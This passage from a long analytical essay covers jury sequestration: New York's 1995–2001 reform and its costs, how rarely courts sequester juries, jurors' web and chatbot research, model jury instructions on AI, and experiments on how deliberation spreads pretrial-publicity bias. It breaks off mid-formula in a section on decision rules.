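Neither decision made sequestration routine, and appeals courts have usually accepted a judge's refusal to order it. In *State v. McLaughlin* (1988), one of several North Carolina cases that Welty summarises, the jurors came from another county and the judge had frequently warned them to avoid outside information. The defendant lost because he had no evidence that any of them had disobeyed. Such evidence is hard to get, because a court learns that a juror read the news at home only if the juror admits it or another person sees it happen.

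### How New York stopped requiring sequestration

New York was the only state that required courts to sequester deliberating juries in every criminal case, according to *Continuing Jury Reform in New York State* (2001), a report by the state's court system. Even in minor cases, jurors who had not reached a verdict by evening went to a hotel. A defendant could waive the requirement, but the judge could not. The courts also struggled to find rooms. During a World Series between New York City's two baseball teams, the hotels that normally housed sequestered Bronx juries were full, and officials warned that jurors would have to sleep some distance away.

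At the courts' urging, the legislature relaxed the rule from July 1995. Judges could now let deliberating jurors go home in all but the most serious cases, which *People v. Marte-Nuesi*, a New York court decision about the new law, lists as class A felonies, such as murder, and class B and C violent felonies. The court accepted that the need to isolate jurors depends on how serious and how notorious a case is. It also held that the legislature was free to change the old rule because it came entirely from statute and did not reflect any common-law right of defendants.

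The law was temporary, and it required the court system to study its effects. By March 1997, the change had spared nearly 6,000 people a night away from home and saved more than $1.85 million. About $1.4 million of that was for security, mainly overtime for the officers who guarded jurors. Lodging accounted for $412,000 and meals for $35,000. Letting jurors go home did not cause more mistrials or increase costs, as some people had predicted it would. People who could not stay overnight for family or religious reasons could now serve, which should make juries more representative.

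The legislature extended the law to 1999 and again to April 2001. By April 1999, it had spared over 14,000 people from sequestration and saved nearly $3.5 million. The court system wanted judges to have discretion in every case, and in 2001 the state abolished the remaining requirement. To do so, it needed an agreement with the court officers' union, whose members expected to lose overtime, so it promised them time-and-a-half for other duties, such as escorting jurors to bus stations at night. Part of the resistance to reform was therefore about overtime pay, not whether sequestration protected verdicts. According to the New York State Unified Court System's *U.S. District Court Policy*, trial judges now decide case by case whether a deliberating jury may separate.

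Accounts of the old rule often say that it affected about 12,000 jurors and cost $4 million a year. The court system's published numbers are lower, but they cover only the less serious cases, where the requirement ended. Between July 1995 and April 1999, that change spared about 3,700 jurors and saved about $930,000 a year. If the larger figures are right, roughly 70% of sequestered jurors sat in the serious cases where the requirement remained. This is possible, since juries may need longer to agree on serious charges, but the published numbers aren't enough to confirm it.

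Four million dollars for 12,000 jurors is about $330 per juror, and the 1997 study implies about $310. The two larger figures are therefore at least consistent with each other, and with a report that describes the burden as thousands of jurors and millions of dollars a year.

### How rare sequestration is

After the Simpson verdict, Tom Munsterman, who directed jury research at the National Center for State Courts, told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that he would be surprised if American courts sequestered juries in as many as 100 of about 150,000 jury trials a year, or one in 1,500.

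Munsterman's guess is too low if it includes juries that stayed in hotels during deliberations. New York's relaxed law spared about 3,700 jurors a year from sequestration, or about 300 juries of twelve, and the most serious cases still required it. Munsterman was probably thinking of juries isolated for most of a trial.

At the other extreme, Welty cites a 2008 article in which Paula Hannaford-Agor reports sequestration in 24% of all trials. He finds this figure strange and suspects that it uses a very broad definition of sequestration. It would be less surprising if it counted juries that stayed together only during the court day. Welty couldn't remember any sequestered juries in North Carolina.

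Courts became more reluctant to sequester juries after the Simpson trial. Welty cites a report that no Los Angeles County jury had been sequestered between that trial and the case against Conrad Murray, Michael Jackson's doctor. Law360's *OJ Simpson's Jury Was Sequestered. Why Not Trump's?* contrasts the Simpson trial with Donald Trump's 2024 criminal trial in New York, in which the jurors went home at night. Under New York law before 1995, they would have had to stay in a hotel if deliberations lasted overnight, unless Trump waived the requirement.

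Some states still require sequestration when a defendant could face execution. Welty gives Missouri as an example, and jurors in Grevious's trial brought luggage to court because of Ohio's rule. These laws protect defendants when a mistake would be worst, but they also apply to capital cases that hardly anyone has heard of. A judge with discretion can reserve sequestration for trials where jurors would find it hard to avoid the coverage.

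### What it costs

The Simpson trial became the standard example of what long sequestration costs. In January 1995, officials expected to pay $85 a night for each room and $35 a day for meals. For 24 people over six months, this comes to about $518,000. Later estimates were much higher. Welty gives nearly $3 million, while Time.Graphics' *The jury is sequestered*, an entry on a timeline website, gives nearly $2 million. (It also gives 265 days instead of 266, probably because it doesn't count both the first day and the last.)

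Rooms and meals can't explain either total. Even if all 24 people had stayed to the end, they would have cost only about $770,000 at the planned rates. Most of the rest presumably paid for guards, as in New York. Sequestration is also expensive in shorter trials. It cost $204,055 for the King jury's 57 days, and an estimate for the murder trial of Casey Anthony in Florida was $360,000.

Jurors may lose income as well. *Continuing Jury Reform in New York State* lists 1998 juror fees of $40 a day in New York and at least $5 in California, where counties could pay more. At $5 a day, a juror would earn $1,330 for 266 days of service, so someone whose employer stopped paying wages could hardly afford to serve.

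Sequestration affects who serves on the jury. Simpson's lawyers at first opposed it partly because whole groups, such as young parents, might ask to be excused. A court that excuses them gets a jury with less outside contact but also less varied experience.

Confinement was hard on many of the jurors who served. A juror in the Denny case ran down the hotel corridor screaming because she couldn't talk to her boyfriend in private. Lionel Cryer, who served on the Simpson jury, needed hospital treatment for high blood pressure during the trial. Munsterman described jurors in another case who secretly built a television antenna out of a coat hanger to watch forbidden programmes.

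But some jurors were glad to be isolated. The Kraft jurors had listened to evidence about the torture and murder of 16 young men, and one juror found it hard to go home each night and behave normally. Two weeks in a hotel was a relief for them. They had much more freedom than the Simpson jurors and far less time to get tired of one another.

### Conflict, dropouts and pressure to finish

Living together can create quarrels that have nothing to do with the evidence. Jurors from several sequestered panels remembered screaming matches during deliberations. William Zamora, who served on the Manson jury, complained to the judge about the bailiffs and his fellow jurors, and said people had endless time to think about trivial things. A man who spent seven weeks on the Simpson jury wrote a memoir in which he denied reports that the jury had split by race, sex, age or class, and described friendships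 and hostilities that crossed all of those lines, according to The New York Review of Books.

Sequestered jurors can also come into conflict with their guards. In April 1995, Lance Ito, the judge in the Simpson trial, replaced three of the deputies guarding the jury. Most of the jurors then refused to leave their hotel until he talked to them. When they were told he would do so only in court, at least 13 of them came dressed partly or entirely in black, according to a newspaper report quoted by Law&Crime. One Black juror, whom Ito later dismissed, had claimed that deputies favoured the white jurors, though another Black juror disagreed.

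These attachments matter because the guards usually come from law enforcement. In *Turner v. State of Louisiana*, discussed earlier, the jurors' guards were also the main prosecution witnesses. Even guards with no role in the case might make jurors more sympathetic to the police. Simpson's lawyers raised a related worry that jurors who felt pampered at public expense might subtly favour the prosecution. The jury acquitted Simpson, so any such effect didn't decide that case, but a single verdict can't rule it out.

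The longer jurors are confined, the more of them a court is likely to lose, and if too few remain, it may have to declare a mistrial and start again. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that by late May, Judge Ito had removed eight members of the O. J. Simpson panel in four months, leaving 12 jurors and four alternates. At that rate, the alternates would have run out in late July. The trial lasted until October, and it finished with a full jury only because the departures slowed.

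Only four of the original 12 jurors remained at the verdict, according to A&E (2025), but sequestration does not explain all the departures. One juror worked for Hertz, the car rental company that had used Simpson as a spokesman, and another had allegedly gambled on the outcome. Ito could have dismissed both even if the jury had not been sequestered. A third juror, who told him "I can't take it anymore", is a better example of the effect of confinement.

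Confinement might also affect how jurors deliberate. Defence lawyers fear that jurors will rush to a verdict so they can go home, and a lone dissenter might give in to the majority for the same reason. Prosecutors worry that a juror who has come to hate the others will refuse to agree with them out of spite. English judges once relied on discomfort to produce agreement, and confining jurors to a hotel may have a similar effect today, though that is not its purpose.

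The Simpson jury took less than four hours to acquit after hearing 126 witnesses. Neil Vidmar, a jury researcher, doubted that it could have evaluated both sides properly in that time. Cryer wasn't sure sequestration was worth it if it led to such a quick deliberation. But the jurors may just have agreed, as people sometimes do after months of evidence. The Kraft and Denny juries also stayed in hotels while they deliberated, and each took about two weeks. These examples suggest that if confinement does hurry jurors, it takes much longer than a few nights to do so.

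Munsterman offered another explanation. He thought the deliberations had in effect begun long before, because jurors who live together notice how others react to the evidence. A juror can raise his eyes after a day of the coroner's testimony and ask how many more days like this there will be, without breaking the rule against discussing the case. Isolating jurors from outsiders therefore exposes them more to one another, including before they have heard the defence.

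Because of these problems, the National Center for State Courts planned to recommend training bailiffs and to suggest letting jurors help make the rules, Munsterman said. The center's 1998 guide, as Welty quotes it, recommends sequestration only in the most serious cases and "for the shortest possible period of time".

### Whether it protects the verdict

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned juries to stay in a hotel or at home and compared their verdicts, and people with long experience of trials disagree about what one would find. Vincent Bugliosi, who prosecuted Manson, thought sequestration was the only serious way to shield a jury from media coverage. Cecil Mills, a Los Angeles judge, believed juries do their job whether or not the court sequesters them. Paul Rothstein, a law professor, preferred to trust jurors living at home to ignore bad information, though experiments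 on instructions to disregard give little support for that trust.

New York's study is the best evidence from real courts. Mistrials should have become more common if jurors who went home had often picked up outside information and courts had often found out, but they didn't. However, many mistrials happen because jurors can't agree, and a juror who reads a damaging news story and then votes to convict doesn't cause one. The study measured the problems that courts noticed, and courts can easily miss this kind of influence.

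The number of juries was also fairly small, since 6,000 jurors make about 500 juries. About 5% of state juries nationwide failed to agree in the mid-1990s, so we might expect about 25 of the 500 to do so, and chance alone could easily raise or lower that number by ten. A modest change would therefore have been hard to detect. Judges also decided which juries to send home, and may have kept the ones they worried about in a hotel. The result supports letting jurors go home when a judge sees no particular risk, as in most trials, but it is much weaker evidence about a trial like Simpson's.

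Sequestration can only prevent exposure that would have happened during the trial. Suppose a damaging story raises a juror's chance of voting to convict by 16 percentage points, the figure from the earlier example with evenly split verdicts. Perfect isolation then lowers the average chance of a guilty vote by 1.6 points if 10% of jurors living at home would have come across the story during the trial, and by 8 points if half would have. The benefit is small when jurors mostly obey instructions to avoid the news, or when the coverage adds nothing to what they already know. It is largest when something important comes out during the trial, such as a confession that the judge has excluded. Nobody has measured how often jurors at home come across such stories, though phones have presumably made them easier to encounter.

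A court also has to consider the harm that sequestration may do through hurried deliberations, lost jurors and jurors' friendships with guards. Nobody has measured how these affect verdicts either. Courts have therefore had to weigh an uncertain benefit against certain, visible costs, which probably explains much of the decline.

### What jurors bring with them

Even perfect isolation cannot remove what jurors learned before they were chosen. Simpson had been in jail for 208 days when his jurors moved to the hotel. During that time, they had lived among neighbours, newspapers and television programmes that discussed his arrest and his violent marriage. In another heavily publicised murder case, a prospective juror who encountered the publicity even at the gym said, "It's in the air. It's everywhere." Cohn quotes this in *Sequestration Would Be Best in Westerfield Trial* to argue for sequestration,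 but it also shows that prospective jurors were exposed to publicity before sequestration could begin.

In *Nebraska Press*, the Supreme Court hoped that isolation would also help the effects of this earlier publicity fade. Isolation does stop new stories from reminding jurors of old ones. In the experiment by Kramer and colleagues, though, a delay weakened the effect of factual publicity but not of emotional publicity. Sequestered jurors also hear about the crime every day in court, which may remind them of what they read. Jurors who arrive leaning towards guilt may interpret each witness's testimony as support for that view, however well the guards screen their newspapers.

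The same limit would apply to a panel that lived in a hotel without access to AI. The organisers could keep chatbots out for a week, but the members would still bring any views that earlier chatbot conversations had shaped.

### Sequestration in 2026

Courts still use sequestration, mostly in capital cases and often in its milder forms. In November 2026, a federal judge in Buffalo ordered partial sequestration for the trial that will decide whether the man who killed ten Black people at a supermarket in 2022 should be executed. According to WKBW, a local television station, the jurors will stay together during breaks and eat lunch as a group in the courthouse, and U.S. marshals will escort them to and from court each day.

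The judge wanted to protect jurors from publicity, guard their privacy and make a long trial easier for them. The order should work well at keeping reporters, protesters and victims' relatives from approaching jurors near the courthouse. It can do little about news jurors see at home, and nothing about what they have heard since 2022. Much of the research on publicity is only indirectly relevant here, because it measures effects on judgments of guilt and this jury has to choose a punishment.

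*Plans develop for sequestering jury in Kei'mani Latigue murder trial* (The Blade, 2026) reported that officials in Toledo were planning in September 2026 to sequester the jury. A year earlier, a judge had refused to rule out the death penalty (*Judge refuses to dismiss death penalty in Kei'mani Latigue case*, The Blade, 2025). If the death penalty remains possible, Ohio's rule for capital cases would require sequestration during deliberations, however much coverage the case had received. The plan is therefore weak evidence that courts are becoming more willing to isolate juries by choice.

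The judge in the retrial of Lindsay Clancy, who is charged with murdering her three young children, may have to decide whether to sequester the jury. Her first trial ended in a mistrial in September 2026, reportedly with 11 jurors in favour of finding her not guilty by reason of insanity and one against. Boyle (2026), in *Should the jury be sequestered in Lindsay Clancy's retrial?*, reports that her lawyer was considering requesting sequestration. Casey Jordan, a criminologist, argued for it. Daniel Hochheiser, a defence lawyer, agreed that it could protect jurors from news coverage and demonstrations near the courthouse, but expected any judge to hesitate because of the burden on jurors.

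The retrial is due to start on March 29, 2027. By then, many prospective jurors may know that 11 of the 12 jurors in the first trial reportedly sided with the defence. This could influence them more than an ordinary news story, because those 11 had seen the evidence. Questions during jury selection might identify people who know about the split, but sequestering them could only keep them from hearing about it again.

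## Phones, web searches and chatbots among jurors

Courts rarely sequester juries any more, so most jurors go home each evening with a phone and a judge's order not to look up the case. In English surveys, between 5% and 12% of jurors admitted searching for things they should not have, and the true rate is probably higher. American judges seldom catch jurors doing this. Chatbots give jurors a new way to break the rule, and a court may struggle to find out what a chatbot told them.

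### What jurors admit

Cheryl Thomas, a jury researcher at University College London, surveyed 668 jurors in 62 cases after their verdicts, according to barnoldlaw's *Jury Fairness* (2010). She found that 12% of jurors in high-profile cases admitted looking online for reports of the case during the trial, and 26% said they had come across such reports online, according to Luft's *MoJ report*. In standard cases, the figures were 5% and 13%.

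Even if each of a jury's 12 members independently has only a 5% chance of searching, 46% of juries will include at least one person who does (1 − 0.95¹²). With a 12% chance, the figure is 78%. The real figures would be lower if jurors who search tend to cluster on the same juries, for instance because some judges explain the rule badly.

Thomas's team later interviewed 239 jurors after 20 verdicts, the Law Gazette reported. According to *Almost a quarter of jurors confused about rules on internet use* (2013), 23% of them misunderstood the rule. Most of these, 16% of all jurors, thought it was stricter than it is and that they couldn't even check their email. The other 7% had misunderstandings that might lead them to break the rule, as 5% thought there was no restriction at all and 2% thought they could look up the case as long as it didn't influence their judgment.

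The most common breach was looking up a legal term, which 6% of jurors had done. Only 1% had looked up the crime scene and 1% the people in the case, or two or three jurors each in a sample of this size. REF's *Influencing law, policy and practice in jury trials in the UK*, a summary of Thomas's work written for an assessment of British university research, reports that 8% used the internet in a legally problematic way.

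A juror who looks up a legal term may be trying to do the job properly. Chatbots are likely to appeal to such jurors because they can explain the term in plain language at any hour, while asking the judge means sending a note and waiting for an answer.

These surveys probably underestimate how many jurors search, because they ask people to admit to something a judge had forbidden and could punish. Some jurors may also say they came across information that they had actually searched for. News Sniffer's *Do media reports influence juries?*, a stored copy of a news report, notes that more jurors admitted seeing information online than admitted looking for it. Many of them probably did see it by accident, for example on a news site's front page, but the survey can't distinguish them from jurors who were embarrassed to say they had searched. A juror who doesn't think of looking up a legal term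 as research will also answer no in good faith.

### What judges notice

The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the U.S. federal courts, has surveyed judges twice about jurors' use of social media. *Jurors' Use of Social Media During Trials and Deliberations* (Dunn, 2011) reports that 508 of 952 judges replied, and 30 of those who replied (6%) had detected such use. *Jurors' and Attorneys' Use of Social Media During Voir Dire* (Dunn, 2014) reports that 494 of 1,021 judges replied, and 33 of those who replied (7%) had detected it in the previous two years. A few of the incidents involved research. One juror googled definitions of words in the judge's instructions, which led to a mistrial, and another was removed from the jury for looking up the defendant's name.

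These are percentages of judges, not jurors, which matters when comparing them with Thomas's figures. Suppose each of the 494 judges held just one trial with 12 jurors in those two years, and that 5% of jurors looked up the case, the rate Thomas found in standard cases. About 227 of the judges would have had at least one such juror, but only 33 noticed anything. The comparison is rough, since Thomas studied a different country and Dunn asked mainly about social media, but it suggests that most breaches go unnoticed.

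Judges depend on other people to tell them when jurors misuse the internet. Of the 27 judges who explained in the later survey how they had found out, 12 had heard from another juror and eight from a lawyer, while only one had seen a juror using a device in the courtroom. Yet a quarter of the jurors in Thomas's second study said they would be uncomfortable reporting another juror's misuse.

About two-thirds of the judges in the later survey called their own preventive measures "very successful". When Dunn asked them to explain, 89% of the 228 who answered said they assumed jurors had obeyed but had no way of knowing, so the high rating mostly reflects their trust in jurors.

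King (1996), in *Juror Delinquency in Criminal Trials in America, 1796-1996*, found similar confidence among judges before smartphones existed. She surveyed 562 trial judges about all kinds of juror misconduct, and in most cities a majority thought it affected few cases. But these judges, too, could report only the misconduct they had learned about.

### Three cases from 2026

On June 16, 2026, two American courts each had to send home a whole group of jurors because one of them had looked something up and told the others.

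Lacy Boles, who says her husband took his own life, was about to stand trial in Georgia on a charge of murdering him in 2019. According to Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026), the court clerk told Judge Dean Bucci on the second day of jury selection that a prospective juror had asked ChatGPT about the case. The juror had shared the answer with others waiting to be questioned. Bucci held the juror in contempt, released the rest of the group and rescheduled jury selection for November.

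In the Los Angeles case, a former housekeeper sued the singer Chris Brown after a security dog mauled her at his home. Curcio (2026), in *Judge Declares Mistrial in Chris Brown Dog-Mauling Trial After Juror Misconduct*, reports that Brown was due to testify first when the judge announced that a juror had searched the internet and shared what he found. The judge declared a mistrial. The court already had another pool of prospective jurors, so it began choosing a new jury at once and planned to restart the trial two days later.

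The Georgia court lost about five months and the Los Angeles court lost two days, but the waiting jury pool explains this difference better than the use of ChatGPT in one case and a web search in the other. In both cases, much of the harm came from people sharing what they had found. If the person who looked something up had kept quiet, the judge might have needed to remove only that person. Neither account describes what the others heard, so we can't tell from these cases whether a chatbot's answer does more harm than a page of search results.

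The Brown case shows how a search can undo a court's precautions. The judge had barred any mention of Brown's 2009 felony assault case, which involved his former girlfriend Rihanna, and had dismissed several prospective jurors who knew about it and felt unable to be impartial. A search for Brown's name could easily have turned up the assault case.

A murder trial in San Fernando, California, collapsed in a similar way that November, after about a month. One juror had checked a witness's Instagram account and told others what she found, according to The Signal's *Juror's social media use prompts mistrial in murder case* (2026). She denied it at first, another juror told the newspaper, and admitted it only after the judge had questioned a juror who had been part of the conversation. The judge removed her, but the court had no alternates left, so he declared a mistrial with only 11 jurors remaining.

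That first denial illustrates why surveys miss breaches. The juror denied a search that at least one colleague knew about, and most people who search alone at home have no witness to contradict them.

Cases like these make the news because they went wrong, so they can't show how common such searches are. *Avoiding the perfect storm of juror contempt*, Thomas's paper on her second study, warns against basing reforms on exceptional cases.

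Chatbot use may be especially easy to miss. National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026), an article for defence lawyers, found no report as of late June of a court overturning a civil verdict because a juror used AI, but it argues that such use has probably gone undetected. It also reports that half of Americans had used a chatbot by 2026, up from a third in 2024. Some jurors have therefore probably consulted one about a case, though we can't tell from this figure how many.

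### What judges tell jurors about AI

American courts publish model instructions that judges can adapt. The Third Circuit's *General Instructions for Civil Cases* (updated March 2026) is written for federal courts in Pennsylvania and neighbouring states. It names Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, YouTube and X but no AI tool, and still gives BlackBerries as an example of a smartphone. But it forbids jurors to use any other electronic tools to get information about the case "or to help you decide the case". A comment tells judges to insert current examples of technology, so a judge could add ChatGPT without waiting for a new edition.

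The Ninth Circuit's *Consideration of Evidence*, for federal courts in the western states, doesn't mention AI either. It dates from December 2020, before ChatGPT existed, but its reference to "X" as the platform formerly known as Twitter shows that it was edited later. It forbids jurors to search the internet, consult reference materials or try in any other way to learn about the case on their own.

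Only New Mexico's proposed wording mentions AI. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Proposed Revisions to the Uniform Jury Instructions* (2025) would add "artificial intelligence (AI) such as ChatGPT" to a list of resources jurors may not use, which already includes Google and Wikipedia. The court invited public comments and received none.

All three instructions would forbid a juror to ask a chatbot for facts about the defendant. They differ more when the juror wants help with reasoning. Suppose a juror types in her notes on two witnesses and asks which is more believable. She may not think of this as research, because she learns no new facts about the case. The Third Circuit's wording clearly covers it, because she is using a tool to help her decide. The Ninth Circuit's wording probably does too, since it forbids communicating about the case with "anyone" through any website or application,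 but she might not count a chatbot as "anyone". Naming ChatGPT, as New Mexico proposes, would leave her less room for doubt. This is a reason to name AI tools in instructions, though no published experiment appears to have tested whether doing so changes what jurors do.

None of the three mentions the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, which people can read without asking for them. The closest wording is in a model instruction that a federal judiciary committee sent to judges in September 2020. According to The Indiana Lawyer, the instruction warns jurors that they might see popups containing information about the case "through no fault of your own". The Ninth Circuit also tells jurors to turn away if they happen to read or hear something about the case in the media, and to report it.

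A juror may read an AI summary in her search results before she realises she should avoid it. For example, a juror in a negligence trial might search for advice about a neighbour's fallen tree and read a summary of what negligence means. She would then have received unauthorised information about the law without intentionally breaking any rule.

Such accidents are probably rare for jurors, because few everyday searches touch on the case. They would be much more common in an AI-free panel deliberating on a broad policy question, since many ordinary searches could bring up a relevant AI summary.

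### Proving what happened and whether it mattered

A judge who learns of a breach must first find out what happened. When a juror has used AI, according to the National Law Review article, this includes finding out which chatbot the juror used, what the juror asked, what it answered and how the answer affected deliberations. Rules about the secrecy of deliberations vary between jurisdictions and may limit what a court can ask.

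In *Remmer v. United States* (1954), which arose from an attempt to bribe a juror, the U.S. Supreme Court held that any private communication with a juror about a pending case is presumed to be prejudicial. The prosecution then has to show that the contact was harmless, so the defendant doesn't have to prove that it changed the verdict.

The presumption has limits. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, a federal appeals court refused in *United States v. Briscoe* (2025) to apply it to a technician who had entered the jury room to help jurors play a video. The trial judge had announced in open court that someone would help them, and nobody had objected. The technician stayed between 5 and 20 minutes, and no juror remembered speaking to him.

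The court contrasted this with two older cases. In one, a stenographer read the judge's instructions aloud in the jury room and might have misread them or stressed the wrong parts. In the other, an FBI agent who had testified against the defendant operated the tape player without the lawyers' knowledge.

A juror's private chatbot session looks more like those cases than like *Briscoe*, because no judge has authorised it and the lawyers don't know about it. A chatbot that explains the judge's instructions also does more than read them aloud, since it chooses its own words and may describe another state's law. But in *Remmer* a person approached a juror, whereas a juror who opens ChatGPT starts the conversation, and no outsider is trying to influence the verdict. Courts could therefore treat the session as juror research and ask for more evidence of harm. This is an inference from the older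 cases, not a settled rule.

The harm from a juror asking a chatbot about a case depends heavily on the answer. In the San Fernando trial, jurors argued about the meaning of "consciously" and "deliberately", two terms in the definition of first-degree murder. If one of them had asked a chatbot about "deliberately" that evening, an answer that matched the judge's definition would probably have done no harm. But a wrong answer, for example that a deliberate killing requires days of planning, might have led the juror to refuse to convict.

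A court can often reopen a web page that a juror read, but it can't reliably recreate a chatbot's answer by asking the same question again. The wording varies between attempts, companies update the models, and the answer depends on what the user typed earlier in the conversation. Without a log of the conversation, the court has to rely on the juror's memory and honesty.

A court that has the log of a juror's chatbot conversation may have better evidence of what was said than it would have of a chat with a neighbour. *Prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs* (Thubron, 2026) describes the trial of a man accused of starting the 2025 Pacific Palisades fire. Prosecutors showed the jury his conversations with ChatGPT, which preserved his questions word for word, including one about whether he could be responsible for a fire that his fallen cigarette had caused.

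A court may not get a juror's chatbot log, though. The juror can delete the conversation or deny having one, and the judge has to know that a chatbot was involved before asking for the log. Lawyers may also request the wrong records. After Lindsay Clancy's first trial ended in a mistrial, her lawyer alleged that a juror had used a phone during deliberations, which Massachusetts prohibits. The allegation is unproven. *Lindsay Clancy's attorney asks judge to investigate the lone juror* (Casey, 2026) reports that the lawyer asked the court to obtain records of the juror's calls and texts between 8 a.m. and 4:30 p.m. on each day of deliberations. Such records could show that a juror had contacted someone, but not that the juror had talked to a chatbot.

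Even a complete log shows only what one juror read. If that juror repeated any of it to the others, the court also has to find out what they heard, and each may remember it differently.

### Bans, explanations, device removal and penalties

Most judges take measures beyond forbidding jurors to do research. The table shows the share of judges who reported each measure in the Federal Judicial Center's two surveys.

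| Measure | 2011 | 2013 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Explained the reason for the ban in plain language | 62% | 74% |
| Instructed jurors at several points in the trial | 53% | 70% |
| Took devices away during deliberations | 29% | 30% |
| Took devices away at the start of each trial day | 22% | 22% |
| Warned jurors about personal consequences | 20% | 25% |
| Required a written pledge | 1% | 2% |

There is little evidence that a ban alone changes behaviour. In the 2011 survey, two of the 30 judges who had not addressed social media had detected jurors using it (7%), compared with 28 of the 478 who had taken some measure (6%). These figures don't show whether the measures worked, because two incidents are far too few for a useful comparison. Some judges may also have started giving warnings only after they caught a juror, and jurors who hear a warning may be more likely to report others.

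Explanations have the best evidence, though it covers jurors' understanding rather than their behaviour. Thomas designed a written notice for English jurors, *Your Legal Responsibilities as a Juror*, and tested it with a large number of juries over eight months. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca, she said it had dramatically improved jurors' understanding of what they may and may not do, and that almost all jurors now understood their legal responsibilities. The notice sets out the rules, connects them with the fairness of the trial and warns that breaking them may be a crime. Since jurors received the explanation and the warning together, the improvement can't be credited to the explanation alone.

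Better understanding of the rule should help with the 7% of jurors who thought it was looser than it is, but it can't do much about those who know the rule and search anyway. A juror who wants to understand the judge's definition of murder may need a better way to find out, such as written directions on the law. REF reports that jurors overwhelmingly wanted these.

Taking phones away prevents searches at court. It would have helped in San Fernando, where the juror who spoke to The Signal said some people used their phones during deliberations because they didn't want to take part in the discussion. But jurors who aren't sequestered get their phones back when they leave. Jurors in northern Indiana's federal courts can't use their phones in the courthouse, yet Chief Judge Jon DeGuilio told The Indiana Lawyer that in the end "we rely on their integrity".

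England has gone furthest in punishing jurors. Even before 2015, it treated forbidden research as contempt of court, and Duncan Lewis, a law firm, mentions a juror who was sentenced to six months in prison for searching online for information about the defendant. In 2015 Parliament made such research a specific criminal offence, as the Law Commission's *Contempt of Court* had recommended. Sharing the research with other jurors became a separate offence, according to another law firm, Kingsley Napley (2015). In the United States, Law&Crime reported that a juror was fined more than $11,000 after doing research that caused a mistrial.

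Nobody appears to have measured whether these penalties reduce searching. Both of Thomas's surveys predate the 2015 offence, so they can't show its effect. King concludes in a history of American juries that preventing misconduct has proved more valuable than punishing it, but this is a judgment about two centuries of practice rather than a test result.

Severe penalties deter people less when they don't expect to be caught, and a juror who asks a chatbot a question at home has good reason to think they won't be. Severe penalties may also make breaches harder to discover. Courts learn of many breaches from other jurors, who may hesitate to report someone they have sat beside for weeks if that person could go to prison. A juror who has already searched also has less reason to admit it, even though an early admission might let the judge replace that juror before the information spreads.

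## How deliberation spreads or corrects bias

Judges rarely find out that a juror has seen outside information, so it matters a great deal what happens when that juror joins the discussion. Courts often assume that the other jurors will correct any errors or that opposing biases will cancel out, but experiments only partly support this. While discussion has moderated some biases, it has strengthened others and passed them to jurors who had seen no publicity. Even when a jury agrees on a verdict, its members may still misremember news reports as testimony and interpret the evidence in a biased way.

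### Juries with mixed exposure

Experiments that give every member of a jury the same publicity can't show whether bias passes from one juror to another. Ruva and Guenther (2017), in *Keep your Bias to Yourself*, put people who had read different stories on the same jury. The defendant was a woman who had killed her husband and claimed self-defence. Some of the 648 students read negative stories about her, some read negative stories about him, and the rest read unrelated stories. About a week later, they watched a video of the trial and deliberated in 126 juries of four to six people. Everyone on a uniform jury had read the same kind of story, while mixed juries were split about evenly between two kinds.

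According to Palo Alto University, 68% of jurors who had read stories against the wife voted guilty before the discussion, and 74% of those who had read stories against the husband voted not guilty. Juries whose members had all read the same kind of story largely kept these leanings. When all had read stories against the husband, 81% of juries acquitted, and 84% of the jurors voted not guilty individually afterwards. Discussion had not corrected their bias and may have added to it slightly.

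On mixed juries, the jurors without publicity did not correct the others either. Jurors who had read unrelated stories, but deliberated with readers of stories against the wife, ended up rating her about as guilty as those readers did. They also rated her as more guilty than did jurors on juries where everyone had read unrelated stories. The mixed juries did not differ significantly from juries where everyone had read stories against her, but there were probably only about 20 juries of each kind, too few to rule out a difference.

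Deliberating on a mixed jury moderated the bias against the husband. Among jurors who had read stories against him, 64% voted not guilty after deliberating on mixed juries, compared with 84% on uniform juries. But some jurors on the mixed juries had read stories against the wife, so part of this improvement may come from one bias offsetting another.

Ruva and Coy (2020) found that bias spread in favour of the defendant instead, in the experiment described earlier about a babysitter accused of murdering a baby. Their 96 juries covered six combinations of publicity, three uniform and three mixed, with 16 juries in each. According to the University of South Florida's *Pretrial Publicity Hinders Prosecutors’ Ability to Prove Guilt*, the articles against the prosecution reported that the baby's parents had criminal pasts and had shown little concern about his injuries. Those against the defendant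 mentioned that another child had died in her care.

Juries whose members had all read articles against the prosecution always acquitted, and they were the only group whose verdicts were clearly biased. When about half the members had read those articles and the rest had read nothing about the case, 13 of 16 juries (81%) acquitted. The articles also affected how guilty the babysitter seemed to the members who hadn't read them.

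Articles against the defendant had less effect. Juries that mixed readers of these articles with unexposed members convicted 38% of the time, as did juries made up entirely of readers. The 38% figure does not show that readers on the mixed juries influenced the others to convict, although the university describes them as doing so. To show that, the rate would have to be higher than among juries that had seen no publicity, and Ruva and Coy found no significant bias in the verdicts of these mixed juries.

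After the discussion, the individual votes of people who had read the articles against the defendant no longer differed significantly from those of people who had seen no publicity. Both groups had become less willing to convict. According to Palo Alto University, Ruva and Coy think discussion reminded jurors of the rules that protect defendants, such as the need for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

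The two experiments therefore produced conflicting results about which kind of publicity spreads. Ruva and Coy suggest that their articles against the prosecution gave jurors an alternative explanation, in which the parents had killed the child. A juror can easily repeat such a story and fit evidence into it. The prosecution's case also seemed weak, which may have helped. Bruschke and colleagues likewise found that only favourable publicity affected conviction rates. But the juries had 25 minutes to deliberate, and in four of the six combinations, two to four of the 16 juries failed to agree. With more time, those juries could have reached verdicts that changed the percentages noticeably.

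### How a decision rule enlarges or shrinks a bias

These uneven results would make sense if the effect of discussion depended on how a group turns its members' opinions into a decision. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, found fewer than 30 studies that compared biases in individuals and groups, and these showed no general tendency for groups to be more or less biased than individuals. To explain why, they used a model that first calculates how often each split of opinion occurs when groups form at random, then assigns each split a chance of leading to a particular decision.

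Suppose that each of twelve jurors independently has a probability p of favouring conviction before the discussion. The probability that exactly k of them do is

π(k) = C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ,

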